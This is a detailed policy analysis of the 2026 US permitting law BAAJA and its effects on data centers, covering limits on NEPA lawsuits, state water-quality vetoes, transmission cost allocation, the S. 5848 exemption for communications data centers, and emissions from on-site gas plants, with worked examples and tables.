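The most important change limits what a court can do if the challengers win. The court can order the agency to correct a poor study, but the permit stays in force while the agency does so. It also cannot halt construction at the start of a case because of a NEPA violation alone. In 2020, a federal judge canceled the Dakota Access oil pipeline's permission to cross under a reservoir because the Army Corps had not studied the risks properly. Today, a judge could not cancel that permission on NEPA grounds.

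Bookbinder overstates the change when he says it "effectively repeals" NEPA. He argues that an agency has little reason to do careful work if a developer cannot lose its permit over a bad study. But by his own account, courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over NEPA, since the agency usually reached the same decision after a second study. The Supreme Court's *Seven County* ruling in 2025 made them more reluctant.

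C2ES Action (2026), the advocacy partner of a climate policy group that supports BAAJA, hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to examine such objections. The firm concluded that courts keep most of their powers under other laws, such as the Clean Water Act, and that agencies will still need a decent environmental analysis to defend their permits under those laws. That is a reasonable answer for a project that pollutes a river, but it is less reassuring to people worried about noise or greenhouse gases, who often have no other federal law to sue under.

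### Water quality, wildlife and historic sites

Section 401 of the Clean Water Act lets states block some projects that need federal permits. If such a project may discharge into protected waters, the federal agency can't issue the permit until the state certifies that the project will meet water quality requirements or waives certification. New York used this power in 2016 to block the Constitution gas pipeline.

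Under BAAJA, a state that rejects a project must be able to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that no reasonable condition would have made the project acceptable. Normally, the party that challenges an agency's decision has to show that the agency was wrong. Bookbinder points out that BAAJA's tougher test applies only when a state rejects a project. A neighbor who challenges an approval still has to show that the state was wrong.

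Seventeen state attorneys general wrote to Senate leaders on 9 November to object to this and other parts of the bill. Legal Planet's *What BAAJA Would Do to Clean Water Act Section 401* (2026) had already called the changes unnecessary. Arnold & Porter's lawyers called the new standard of evidence "likely meaningful" but "by no means insurmountable". They noted that states can still enforce their own water quality standards, including those that protect uses such as fishing and swimming.

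The substitute made some concessions to the states. They can refuse incomplete applications, and they decide which conditions a project needs. A state with good data and enough staff can probably still stop a harmful project, but a state with neither may find it safer to approve it with conditions.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was narrowing these state reviews at the same time. It proposed new rules in January 2026, according to Harvard EELP's *Section 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026). *Federal Water Tap, December 7, 2026* (Walton, 2026) covered both the EPA's move to limit the reviews and BAAJA's enactment. If states block fewer pipelines from now on, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from BAAJA.

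The law also affects permits for filling wetlands and streams under Section 404 of the same act. The Army Corps issues general permits that cover whole categories of similar projects, so developers can avoid a longer individual application. BAAJA doubles the life of these general permits to ten years and writes several into law, including the one for oil and gas pipelines.

The law sets a timetable for federal consultations on endangered species and lets the Interior Department hand them over to states. Bookbinder fears that the protections would become a "dead letter" in states that care little about wildlife. The substitute added a requirement that the department take the job back from a state that does it badly. It also added a safeguard mainly for developers, who can choose to deal with the federal government instead of the state.

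The changes to historic preservation are smaller, because the old law required agencies to consider damage to historic places but did not forbid it. An agency can now decide that "other considerations" outweigh preservation, and courts will presumptively have no power to review that decision. This matters most to tribes with sacred sites near a project, since consultation was often their main chance to change its route.

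### Pipelines and power lines

The law does more for the infrastructure around data centers than for the buildings. It excludes two kinds of work from detailed NEPA review, according to *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026) from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that supports the exclusions. One is reconductoring, or replacing the wires on an existing power line with ones that can carry more electricity. The other is upgrading existing gas pipelines. Both could bring more energy to a data center without a new route.

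New interstate gas pipelines still need FERC's approval, but developers face shorter lawsuits and weaker state water reviews. Bookbinder thinks the law goes further and exempts gas pipelines and transmission lines from Section 401, except for minor discharges such as those from a pipeline's compressor stations. If he is right, states have lost much of the power that New York used in 2016. Arnold & Porter's lawyers thought state standards could still cover some of the harms that worried the attorneys general, so the courts will probably have to settle the question.

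The law's main change for long-distance power lines lets FERC take over contested cases after 12 months, which Senator Mike Rounds complained about. This could save years on a line that one state has refused to approve, but it does not shorten the time needed to buy land, order transformers and build the line.

The law also aims to speed up the "interconnection queue", where new power plants wait for permission to connect to the grid. The relevant section of the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) covers generators. Data centers wait separately while a utility checks that it can serve such a large customer and builds whatever is missing. A data center would benefit indirectly if a shortage of power plants was delaying its connection, but not if the problem was an overloaded local substation.

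The difference between federal and state permits is just as important. In *Permitting the AI Bubble*, a newsletter article against the bill, Johnson (2026) uses Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico as an example of why the industry needed BAAJA. The data center is supposed to run on 2.45 gigawatts of gas power, but state permitting problems have delayed its pipeline, and Oracle has been preparing to truck in liquefied gas. Unless those problems involve Section 401, the new law probably won't solve them.

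### Protection for permits already granted

The law's "project certainty" section limits the government's power to cancel or substantially change a federal permit after granting it. It covers permits in effect on or after 6 November 2026. A project's owner can seek relief under the section only once the project has all the federal permits it needs. The section does little to speed up a data center's approval, but it makes the approval more valuable because lenders have less reason to fear that the next president will withdraw it.

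Bookbinder considers this the worst part of the law. He argues that it shields any project with a federal permit from later changes in federal law, and that agencies will be too afraid of paying damages to test the exceptions. Arnold & Porter's lawyers point to an exemption for actions that an agency takes "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation", which they say covers new pollution rules that apply to everyone.

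The lawyers' reading of the text seems better. The Senate Democrats' summary also describes exceptions for harm to human health and the environment, and a requirement that developers prove bad faith to collect additional damages. But Bookbinder could be right about fear even if his legal reading is wrong, because an agency that might lose an expensive case may leave a bad permit alone.

### The dispute over public land

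The federal government was already considering its land for data centers before BAAJA. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to find federal sites for AI data centers. President Trump replaced that order with his own in July 2025, directing the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make suitable land available. The Energy Department chose four of its sites, including the Idaho National Laboratory and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

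Conservation groups worry more about the Bureau of Land Management's open land, which the bureau can lease or sell to companies. BAAJA does not appear to require the bureau to offer any land for data centers. The only heading in the substitute's table of contents that names data centers is for a community assistance program.

The law's general rules help a data center on public land. The lease would be a federal authorization, so the company would get the deadlines, the limits on lawsuits, and protection against a later administration that wanted the land back. Lavelle (2026) reported in *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* that opponents feared the bill would lock in the Trump administration's decisions on federal land. That fear is reasonable, since an administration that favors data centers could sign many leases before it leaves office.

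Senators Wyden and Merkley, who held up the bill for a day, wanted to ban data centers from public land. The Senate then passed the bill, apparently without their restriction. A ban would have removed one of the clearest ways the law helps data centers, and it would not have slowed power lines or geothermal plants. It would also have kept data centers off public land with little conservation value, such as old industrial sites, unless the senators had made exceptions.

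Federal land also matters because counties have little power to zone it. The local bans that voters approved in November could stop a data center on private farmland, but a similar ban might have no effect on federal land. State environmental laws generally still apply there. If the government sells the land instead of leasing it, the county regains its usual authority.

So far, most developers are looking outside federal land. *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research that found the most proposed capacity in Pennsylvania (32.2 gigawatts), Texas (30.2) and Virginia (24.9). The federal government owns very little of Pennsylvania or Texas. Conflict is more likely in Wyoming, where proposed capacity is several times existing capacity and nearly half the land is federal.

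### A 500-megawatt data center on private land

Suppose a company wants to build a data center on farmland outside a small town and draw 500 megawatts from the grid. A small stream and some wetlands cross one corner of the site.

The company first asks the county to rezone the land. If the county board refuses, the project ends, and BAAJA gives the company no appeal. If the board agrees, the company applies for building permits and a state air permit for its backup generators. It would need about 200 generators of 2.5 megawatts each to cover the full load.

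States keep full control of these air permits. In July 2026, a Microsoft data center in Virginia ran its diesel generators for 24 hours, and the state later proposed fining the company about $2.5 million for exceeding its permit limits. Johnson cites this as an example of how the industry affects its neighbors. BAAJA would not have made it easier for Microsoft to get the permit or avoid the fine.

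If the company moves the buildings away from the wetlands in that corner, it may need no federal permit. If it fills some of the wetlands, it needs the Army Corps' approval, and the state may have to certify the project under Section 401. A general permit may be enough if the company fills no more than half an acre.

| Approval | Who decides | What BAAJA changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rezoning or special permit | County or city | Nothing |
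| Building permits | County or city | Nothing |
| Air permit for generators | State | Nothing |
| Water supply and sewer connection | Local utility and state | Nothing |
| Discharging cooling water into a river, if the company does so | Usually the state | Permits can last ten years instead of five |
| Filling wetlands, if the company does so | Army Corps, usually with state certification | Faster review, fewer lawsuits and a weaker state veto |
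| Species and historic reviews, if the Corps is involved | Federal agencies, with states and tribes | Tighter timetable and less court review |
| Grid connection | Utility, under state and regional rules | New rules on charges, but little direct effect on timing |
| New long-distance power line, if the utility needs one | Usually the state | FERC can take over some contested cases |

The grid connection will probably take the longest. Gibbs, citing the Berkeley researchers, reports that waits in areas with limited capacity commonly run four to seven years, and some utilities quote up to ten. If this company has to wait five years for power, getting its wetlands permit six months sooner will not help it open earlier.

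The result is different if the utility can't serve the company until it finishes a new power line across several states. If BAAJA gets that line approved two years earlier, the data center might open up to two years earlier, even though its own permits take just as long as before.

### A data center on federal land with its own gas plant

Now suppose the company leases a desert site from the Bureau of Land Management. It plans to build a 500-megawatt data center, a gas plant large enough to run it and a 60-mile pipeline to the interstate gas network. The pipeline crosses several streams, and protected tortoises live on part of the route.

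The company asks the bureau for a lease. Before deciding, the bureau checks whether its plan for the area allows industrial use, and may have to amend the plan if it doesn't. If the pipeline counts as interstate, the company also applies to FERC. A pipeline that stays within one state may need only the state's approval, which would leave problems like Oracle's largely unsolved.

One agency leads the environmental review, and the others contribute. A project of this size would almost certainly need a full impact statement. At the same time, wildlife officials study the effects on the tortoise, and the agencies consult the state and tribes about historic sites. The company also applies to the state for water rights and an air permit for the gas plant.

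| Approval | Who decides | What BAAJA changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lease of the site | Bureau of Land Management | Deadlines, limits on lawsuits and protection from later cancellation |
| Interstate pipeline | FERC | The same, with NEPA cases going to the D.C. appeals court |
| Pipeline route across public land | Bureau of Land Management | The same as for the lease |
| Stream crossings | Army Corps, usually with state certification | Longer-lasting general permits and a weaker state veto |
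| Endangered species review | Federal wildlife officials, or a state that takes over | Timetable and possible transfer to the state |
| Historic preservation | Federal agencies, after consulting the state and tribes | More discretion for agencies and less court review |
| Air permit for the gas plant | State | Nothing |
| Water rights | State | Nothing |
| Zoning | County, if it has any power over the site | Nothing |

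Suppose the impact statement takes two years and the bureau signs the lease in June 2030. Opponents now have until November 2030 to challenge the bureau's NEPA review of the lease, instead of June 2036 under the old rules. If they sue and win in 2032, a judge can no longer cancel the lease over the flawed study, and the company keeps building while the bureau corrects the study.

BAAJA may not speed up the approval much if the agencies were already going to meet their two-year deadline. Its larger effect comes after approval, when the company can borrow money and start building with less fear that a court or a new president will stop the project. The company still needs the state's air permit and gas turbines, and BAAJA doesn't speed up either.

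### How much time the law could save

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how many months BAAJA will save a typical data center. Most figures in the debate give the length of the old process, which is only an upper limit on the time the law could save.

Supporters expect a lot from the new law. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) called the bill the most ambitious attempt to streamline infrastructure permitting in modern American history. ACC estimates that projects needing a high level of review take an average of four years to permit, which would leave plenty of room for improvement. But the median for impact statements in 2024 was only 2.2 years. ACC's average may include older projects or time spent on other permits, and a few very slow projects can raise an average well above the median.

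Lawsuits could account for more of the savings. The House Natural Resources Committee (2024), then under Republican control, said that lawsuits over impact statements take an average of 4.2 years to resolve. That figure probably comes from cases that reached an appeals court, which tend to be the slowest. Construction also continues during many lawsuits, so a four-year case does not usually mean a four-year delay. Skipping the district court should still save time, and developers who used to wait for a case to end before building may now start earlier.

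Opponents disagree about how much the law will speed up approvals. Earthjustice warned that it would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout", according to Heatmap. Clean Water Action's *BAAJA is Sacrificing Clean Water for a Gamble* (2026) argued that weakening water protections would do little to reduce the delays that supporters complained of. Both could be right, since the limits on NEPA lawsuits might save far more time than the changes to water reviews.

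Independent sources are more cautious. The Congressional Research Service said only that the bill could "potentially expedite" projects. The Berkeley figures on grid connections suggest that, for many data centers, federal permitting is not the longest step. A fair guess is that the law directly saves a typical data center on private land between no time and a few months. It could save a year or more if the project depends on a contested power line or pipeline, or if a lawsuit would have stopped construction on federal land.

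The law's effect on approval times also depends heavily on rules that agencies have not yet written. The September bill gave each federal agency 180 days after enactment to revise its NEPA procedures, and the Democrats' summary of later changes does not mention a different period. If the final law kept that period, the deadline is 1 June 2027. *BAAJA implementation* (Johansson, 2026) describes separate deadlines for agencies to standardize their permit data and improve their computer systems, the first of which is 60 days after enactment.

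These rules will determine, among other things, when an application is complete enough for the review period to begin. An agency that keeps asking for more documents could delay a project without missing a deadline. States get a transition period to write their own rules on what counts as a complete application under Section 401, and the Interior Department has to decide which states can take over endangered species reviews. For the first year or so, some approvals may take longer than before, because officials will be learning the new system while they process applications.

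## Who pays for the grid that data centers need

Supporters of BAAJA promised that it would stop data centers from raising other people's electricity bills. Its rule against this appears firm for high-voltage transmission costs, a fairly small part of most bills, but it leaves most other costs to the states. On the day President Trump signed the law, the Senate passed another bill, S. 5848, that would exempt some data centers from the rule.

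### How grid costs reach household bills

Electricity rates mainly reflect the cost of generating power and the cost of delivering it, and state utility commissions approve them, according to Latham & Watkins' *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026), a law firm's report. Roughly speaking, a utility adds up its yearly costs and divides them by the electricity it sells. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) expressed this as a formula, which in simpler notation is:

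Average price = (r × B + C) / Q

B is the value of the lines, substations and power plants that customers are still paying for, and r is the yearly return the utility is allowed to earn on them. C is other costs, such as fuel, and Q is the amount of electricity sold. A new data center raises Q, which by itself lowers the price for everyone. But if the utility has to build a new line for the data center, B rises too, and the price may go up or down.

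Regulators divide the total cost among classes of customers, such as households and factories, according to what each class costs to serve. This is fairly easy for a substation that serves one factory but harder for a long power line that many customers use, so utilities often spread the cost of such a line among all the customers who use it. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026) adds that differences in local grids, markets and regulations make it hard to say which costs data centers caused.

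Suppose a utility sells 20 million megawatt-hours a year and its transmission lines cost $480 million a year. That is $24 per megawatt-hour, so a household that uses 10 megawatt-hours pays $240. A 500-megawatt data center then connects and uses 4 million megawatt-hours a year. To serve it, the utility builds a $1.2 billion line, which adds $120 million a year to its costs.

| Who pays | Household's yearly charge | Data center's yearly charge |
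| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the data center connects | $240 | None |
| All customers share the cost of all lines | $250 | $100 million |
| The data center pays for the new line only | $240 | $120 million |
| The data center pays for the new line and a normal share of the older ones | $200 | $200 million |

If all customers share the cost of the new line, the household pays $10 more for a line it didn't need. If the data center pays the full cost of the new line and nothing toward the older ones, the household's charge doesn't change. If the data center also helps pay for the older lines, the household's charge falls.

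The result depends heavily on the price of the new line. If the line cost half as much, the household's charge would fall to $225 even with all customers sharing the cost. This is one reason both sides can find real cases that support them.

Data centers can also raise other customers' bills in less visible ways. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (2025), from Harvard Law School's Electricity Law Initiative, warns that utilities can shift costs through secret contracts, for example by giving a data center a low price and recovering the difference from everyone else. A developer might also cancel its project after the utility has built a power line for it. And data centers compete with other customers for power, which can raise the price of electricity even if they pay for all the lines they need.

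The evidence on how much data centers have raised bills so far is mixed. The consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics (E3, 2025) found that Amazon's data centers paid more than the extra cost of serving them, by about $3.4 million for a typical 100-megawatt facility. Amazon appears to have commissioned the study, which looked at data centers individually and so doesn't show their combined effect on power prices. In a broader review, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), E3 reported that fuel costs, market rules and power plant closures also affect rates.

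In October 2026, FERC approved new transmission rules for large customers of Duke Energy Carolinas. Commissioner David Rosner called the rules "meaningful, if imperfect", but said consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*). Three months earlier, FERC had ordered PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, to justify or change its rules for large customers. Consumer advocates from five states complained that the order did not address who pays for upgrades to the shared network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

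### What BAAJA requires

Citing a fact sheet by Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's four sponsors, Edwards reported that BAAJA directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. FERC would have to write a rule, and utilities would then have to change their charges. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) say in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that utilities would have to charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to lower other customers' transmission charges.

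*BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), from Evergreen Action, a climate group that supported the bill, says data centers would pay "their full share, and then some." That seems to match the last row of the table, where the data center pays for its own line and part of the older ones.

Earlier bills give a rough idea of what "large" might mean. H.R. 9340, a bipartisan bill that a House committee advanced in July 2026, set the threshold at 100 megawatts. Heinrich's own GRID Savings Act set a higher threshold, according to Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat’s answer to Trump’s ratepayer protection pledge*. A one-gigawatt AI campus would easily exceed either threshold, but many ordinary data centers would not.

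The two bills also show how hard it is to write a rule that is both broad and binding. H.R. 9340 covered power plants, transmission and local wires, but it only required state commissions to consider making data centers pay. Heinrich's bill covered only transmission, because FERC has much more authority over transmission than over the rest of a household's electricity bill.

Kircher and Cha (2026), two academics who opposed BAAJA, write in *BAAJA, data centers, and (un)affordability* that the bill has a similar limit. They found that the 12 November text gave FERC clear duties and deadlines only for transmission, which makes up about 15 percent of the average electricity bill. For the other 85 percent, they said, BAAJA mostly listed voluntary steps for states.

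Goggin and colleagues take a much more favorable view of the bill, but they too describe its "Ratepayer Protection Floor" as a set of policies that states could adopt. That makes Kircher and Cha's reading more credible, and Heinrich's summary probably overstates the bill's protections. A state commission can protect households if it wants to, but one that is close to its utilities may do very little. Utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have a reason to put the cost of new lines into the general rates.

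Some states already have strong rules. In 2025, Ohio's utility commission ordered new data centers in AEP Ohio's territory to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. This rule protects other customers if a data center turns out smaller than planned. Evergreen Action says BAAJA also keeps families from paying when a developer abandons a project, but this too may depend on the states.

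FERC has little authority over transmission rates on Texas's main grid, which is mostly separate from the rest of the country's. Unless BAAJA expanded that authority, the firmest part of the payment rule won't apply to most of Texas, which is among the states with the most proposed data center capacity. Texas passed its own law on large electricity users in 2025.

According to Edwards, states may use the money from data centers to reduce existing customers' rates. Utilities will also have to report the electricity they sell to data centers separately. Official statistics usually group data centers with shops and offices as commercial customers, so separate reporting should make it easier to check whether data centers cover the cost of supplying them.

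Kircher and Cha point out that BAAJA does nothing comparable for customers who heat their homes with gas. Those customers may have to help pay for pipelines that serve data centers, and demand from data centers may raise the price of gas. The two academics also warn that higher grid charges could push developers toward on-site gas plants.

The law has separate rules for dividing the cost of long power lines among regions. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called these rules "by far probably the most important part of this bill" (DiGangi, 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks*). They matter because states often agree that a line is useful but disagree about who should pay for it.

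None of this will change bills immediately. FERC rules often take a year or more to write, and utilities then need time to change their rates. BAAJA also gives the commission a lot of other work, and McCarthy (2026) writes in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the main question is how to prioritize it.

### The $55 billion estimate

Supporters most often cited a figure from Grid Strategies, a power consultancy near Washington. Goggin and colleagues estimated that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers under BAAJA, $35 billion more than under existing policy. Heinrich's office cited both amounts as totals for the next decade.

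Arnold Ventures, whose founder had a financial interest in the bill, supported the study. That is a good reason to look for an independent estimate, though it doesn't make the number wrong.

The total depends on how many data centers connect to the grid, how much new transmission they need and how much of the cost FERC makes them pay. The number of data centers is especially uncertain. Edwards cites a Department of Energy estimate that they will use between 6.7 and 12 percent of US electricity in 2028, up from 4.4 percent in 2023. If many generate their own power, utilities will collect less.

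The $35 billion would come to $3.5 billion a year. Households use roughly 40 percent of the electricity that doesn't go to data centers, so if they got the same share of the money, each household would save about $10 a year.

The research firm Rhodium Group expects larger savings from the whole bill. *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA* (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026) projects that household electricity bills would be $50 to $78 a year lower in 2040 than without the legislation. A second study, *The Impact of Permitting Reform on State-level Residential Electricity Prices and Bills* (Kolus, Gaffney and colleagues, 2026), puts the savings at $41 to $66 in 2035 and projects lower electricity bills in at least 46 states.

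Only part of those savings would come from the payment rule. Kolus and colleagues found that the transmission provisions alone would cut bills by 1 to 2 percent in 2035, while all the provisions they modeled would cut residential prices by 3 to 4 percent. The difference includes the effects of provisions on gas pipelines and wind project permits as well as the payment rule.

Both studies also treat the rule as a complete ban on passing data centers' costs to other customers. If the rule is binding only for transmission, the savings will be smaller. But Kolus and colleagues think their estimates are conservative, because they left out other provisions of the legislation that would probably lower customers' bills.

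Kircher and Cha say that savings of $3 to $6 a month, years from now, would be hard to distinguish from the effects of weather or inflation. This is a fair criticism of a bill with "affordability" in its name. But the rule is also meant to prevent increases, and customers don't see the increases they avoid. Kolus and colleagues expect data centers to cause 61 to 70 percent of the growth in electricity demand between 2025 and 2035, so a mistake in dividing the costs could be expensive.

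### S. 5848 and the communications exemption

S. 5848 would change BAAJA before FERC has written the payment rule. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, brought it up on 3 December, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, so no senator objected and there was no recorded vote. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson, 2026), which opposes the change, reports that the sponsors had originally meant to include the text in BAAJA as a final technical amendment.

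Citing Bloomberg, Johnson reports that the bill would exempt data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or other communications services from paying for grid upgrades. There is a sensible case for a narrow exemption, because phone and broadband companies keep network equipment in buildings that aren't AI data centers, and charging them more could raise phone and internet prices.

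The environmental law group Earthjustice fears that the exemption is much broader. In an analysis that Johnson quotes, it said the effect was "not certain" but the wording could cover all cloud services, including Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. The wording could also cover companies that run AI models for users, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, and SpaceX's Starlink facilities.

Earthjustice is concerned about the term "information services". Federal communications law defines an information service broadly, as roughly any service that lets people store, process or retrieve information over a telecommunications connection. If S. 5848 uses that definition, a chatbot could plausibly qualify. A data center that only trains AI models would have a weaker claim, because it doesn't serve the public. Many campuses do both kinds of work, so regulators would have to decide what each one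 is "primarily" for.

Johnson's article includes no reply from the sponsors. Their plan to pass the text as a technical amendment suggests that they saw it as a minor clarification. A court might reject Earthjustice's reading, since judges are reluctant to interpret an exception so broadly that little remains of the rule. But companies would have a strong incentive to try to claim the exemption, and Congress could prevent the problem by stating that cloud and AI services don't qualify. Grid Strategies published its $55 billion estimate a month before the Senate passed S. 5848, so the figure probably doesn't account for a broad exemption.

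The House had not voted on S. 5848 as of 5 December 2026. Johnson expected a vote on Tuesday, 8 December, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. BAAJA got 249 of 425 votes in the House. With the same turnout, S. 5848 would need 284 votes, so some members who voted against BAAJA would have to support it.

Opponents have started to organize. Food and Water Watch set up a phone line for people to call their representatives. A draft letter to House leaders, *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), objects that the Senate acted without a debate or a vote.

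Some of those members may like other parts of S. 5848. It would let FERC require transmission developers to restore land they damage, and developers would have to keep a record of their contacts with landowners. Both changes respond to some complaints from farm states. The bill also changes which federally funded projects need historic preservation reviews, though the National Congress of American Indians said an earlier draft didn't resolve its concerns. The fast procedure doesn't allow floor amendments, so members can't remove the exemption while keeping the landowner protections.

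### How this compares with what ACC asked for

BAAJA makes data centers responsible for the transmission costs they cause. The law is more specific than ACC's request for "fair and reasonable cost allocation", which left open how much data centers should pay.

ACC generally dislikes mandates, but the payment rule is one that fits its belief in markets. A company that has to pay for its own grid upgrades has a reason to build where the grid is already strong, such as at an old industrial site, which is where ACC wants data centers to go. The company has less reason to do so if other customers share the cost.

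ACC's position on S. 5848 could therefore show how independent it is of its funders. If Earthjustice is right, the exemption could benefit Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic's Claude, and DeSmog named both companies as ACC funders. Opposing the exemption would be consistent with ACC's market principles but could cost both companies money.

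## Whether faster permits bring gas or cleaner power

ACC advises data centers to invest in advanced nuclear, geothermal, and renewables with storage. So far, developers who build their own power plants have mostly chosen gas. BAAJA makes both gas pipelines and clean energy projects easier to approve. Two independent studies project that it will lower US emissions, mainly because wind and solar farms need the power lines it speeds up. How much emissions fall depends partly on whether the Trump administration stops holding up wind and solar projects.

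### What developers are building

In August 2026, OpenAI signed on as the tenant of a data center that SB Energy is developing in Pike County, Ohio. The plans include 10 gigawatts of new power supply, 9.2 of them from gas, according to Latitude Media's *The problem with the US gas bonanza for data centers* (2026).

Chevron is building a gas plant in west Texas for a Microsoft data center. Amazon is backing another project in the area, GW Ranch, which would have 7.65 gigawatts of gas power. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also back projects with on-site gas plants. Two of ACC's reported funders are backing a kind of power plant that ACC's advice to developers leaves out.

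Technology companies pay for cleaner power too. Amazon is considering solar panels and batteries for its Texas site, and Google is investing billions of dollars in solar, wind, geothermal, nuclear and storage projects. Many data centers still rely on the public grid, which supplied data centers with about 64.4 gigawatts in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to S&P Global. That figure includes cryptocurrency mining.

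Two of BAAJA's four sponsors, Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, were worried about the gas plants months before they introduced the bill. Senator Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Heinrich Probe AI Companies* announced that the three senators had asked eight companies why they planned to rely entirely or mostly on gas.

### Why developers choose gas

The main reason is speed, since developers can wait years for a grid connection but can build an on-site plant without approval from the utility or the grid operator. David Pomerantz, the utility watchdog, told Day and Chediak that companies were under "immense" pressure to get power fast and were "sort of agnostic if it is clean or dirty."

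A gas plant can also run day and night. A wind or solar farm can't do that alone, and batteries could not yet store enough energy to fill the gaps, according to The Texas Tribune's *Data centers are building their own gas power plants in Texas* (2025), which also reported that the first small nuclear reactors were about a decade away from commercial use. A developer could still burn much less gas by combining a gas plant with solar panels and batteries, but that takes more land and equipment.

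A shortage of turbines is also slowing the growth of gas power. Manufacturers' backlogs stretch through 2030, according to *Betting big on data centers* (2026), a report by Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks energy projects worldwide. Many developers are therefore turning to reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines, or to small turbines adapted from jet engines. These are available sooner, but they burn more gas and pollute more per unit of electricity than a combined-cycle plant, which uses the heat of its exhaust to generate extra power.

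Pipelines can hold up a project too, as Oracle found in New Mexico.

Some states are trying to steer developers toward clean power. Michigan offers large data centers a sales tax exemption only if they get 90 percent of their power from clean sources within six years, according to ABC News' *As gas plants rise to power AI, renewable energy allies are fighting* (2026). Minnesota and Oregon have told regulators to keep data centers' power supply in line with state climate goals. Michigan's rule is closer to ACC's approach, since a company can decline the tax break and use whatever power it likes.

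### Where the 189-gigawatt figure comes from

The 185 groups that opposed BAAJA in October said gas capacity under development for data centers had grown from roughly 4 gigawatts in early 2024 to more than 189. Their letter, which NYPIRG published, cites a WIRED article from 25 August 2026. That day, Global Energy Monitor released a report by Martos (2026) with a count of exactly 189 gigawatts. The report doesn't include the 4-gigawatt figure, which probably comes from Global Energy Monitor's older data.

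The count includes plants on a data center's own site and plants elsewhere that mainly serve data centers. It covers every stage from the first announcement to construction, and very little of it has reached construction:

| Stage | Gas capacity for data centers |
| --- | --- |
| Announced or in pre-construction | About 172 GW |
| Under construction | 16.9 GW |
| Total in development | 189 GW |
| Already operating | Not in the total |

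Only about 9 percent of the 189 gigawatts is under construction. More than half of the projects have no named turbine or engine manufacturer, and nearly a quarter have no start year. Martos said it was "nearly impossible" to tell the serious proposals from the fanciful ones.

About 30 percent of proposed US gas projects have historically reached commercial operation, according to Michael Thomas of the research firm Cleanview, quoted in Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). Thomas expects only 20 to 25 percent of the current proposals to succeed, because so many depend on uncertain data centers. At 20 to 30 percent, developers would finish between 38 and 57 of the 189 gigawatts, which is still a lot of gas power but much less than the letter suggests.

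Planned gas capacity for data centers nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, before senators introduced BAAJA. So developers didn't need the law to plan gas plants, although it may help them finish some.

### What a one-gigawatt gas plant emits

Suppose a developer builds a 1-gigawatt gas plant for a data center. Its yearly emissions depend on how hard it runs and how efficiently it burns gas:

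Emissions = capacity × hours in the year × share of capacity used × emissions per megawatt-hour

Day and Chediak calculated that 126 gigawatts of proposed on-site plants would emit 318 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year if they ran at 60 percent of capacity. That is about 0.48 metric tons per megawatt-hour for the simpler type of plant they assumed, compared with roughly 0.35 for a combined-cycle plant. A 1,000-megawatt plant of the simpler type, also running at 60 percent, would emit about 2.5 million metric tons a year (1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.6 × 0.48).

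| Share of capacity used | Simple plant | Combined-cycle plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 percent | 2.5 million metric tons | 1.8 million |
| 90 percent | 3.8 million | 2.8 million |
| 100 percent | 4.2 million | 3.1 million |

Data centers run almost constantly, but a plant without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns, so it will probably run at 60 to 90 percent of its capacity on average. At 90 percent, the simple plant would emit about as much as 800,000 cars.

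Real permits give similar numbers. Texas allowed GW Ranch to emit more than 30 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, or about 3.9 million tons per gigawatt. A WIRED review, summarized in Particle.news' *U.S. Data Center Boom Drives Rush to On-Site Gas Power*, found 11 gas-powered data centers that together have permits for more than 129 million tons a year. At GW Ranch's rate, that would be about 33 gigawatts of permitted plants. Actual emissions could be lower, because a permit sets a legal maximum and a developer may never build the plant.

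The 318 million metric tons would add about 20 percent to the US power industry's emissions. If developers build only 20 to 30 percent of the proposed plants, the increase would be about 4 to 6 percent. Neither estimate includes methane that leaks from gas wells and pipelines. The three senators warned that gas power without methane controls can do as much climate damage as coal.

### How BAAJA helps gas

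BAAJA mainly helps gas by making it easier to upgrade existing pipelines and harder to stop new interstate ones.

Faster reviews may not save pipelines much time, because their reviews were already fairly quick. The median pipeline took 15 months to complete an environmental impact statement, compared with 34 months for a transmission line, according to King and colleagues. The limits on lawsuits and state vetoes probably matter more.

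Some of the extra gas will go abroad. King and colleagues project that the law will raise exports of liquefied natural gas by 8 to 15 percent, on top of a large increase that they expect anyway.

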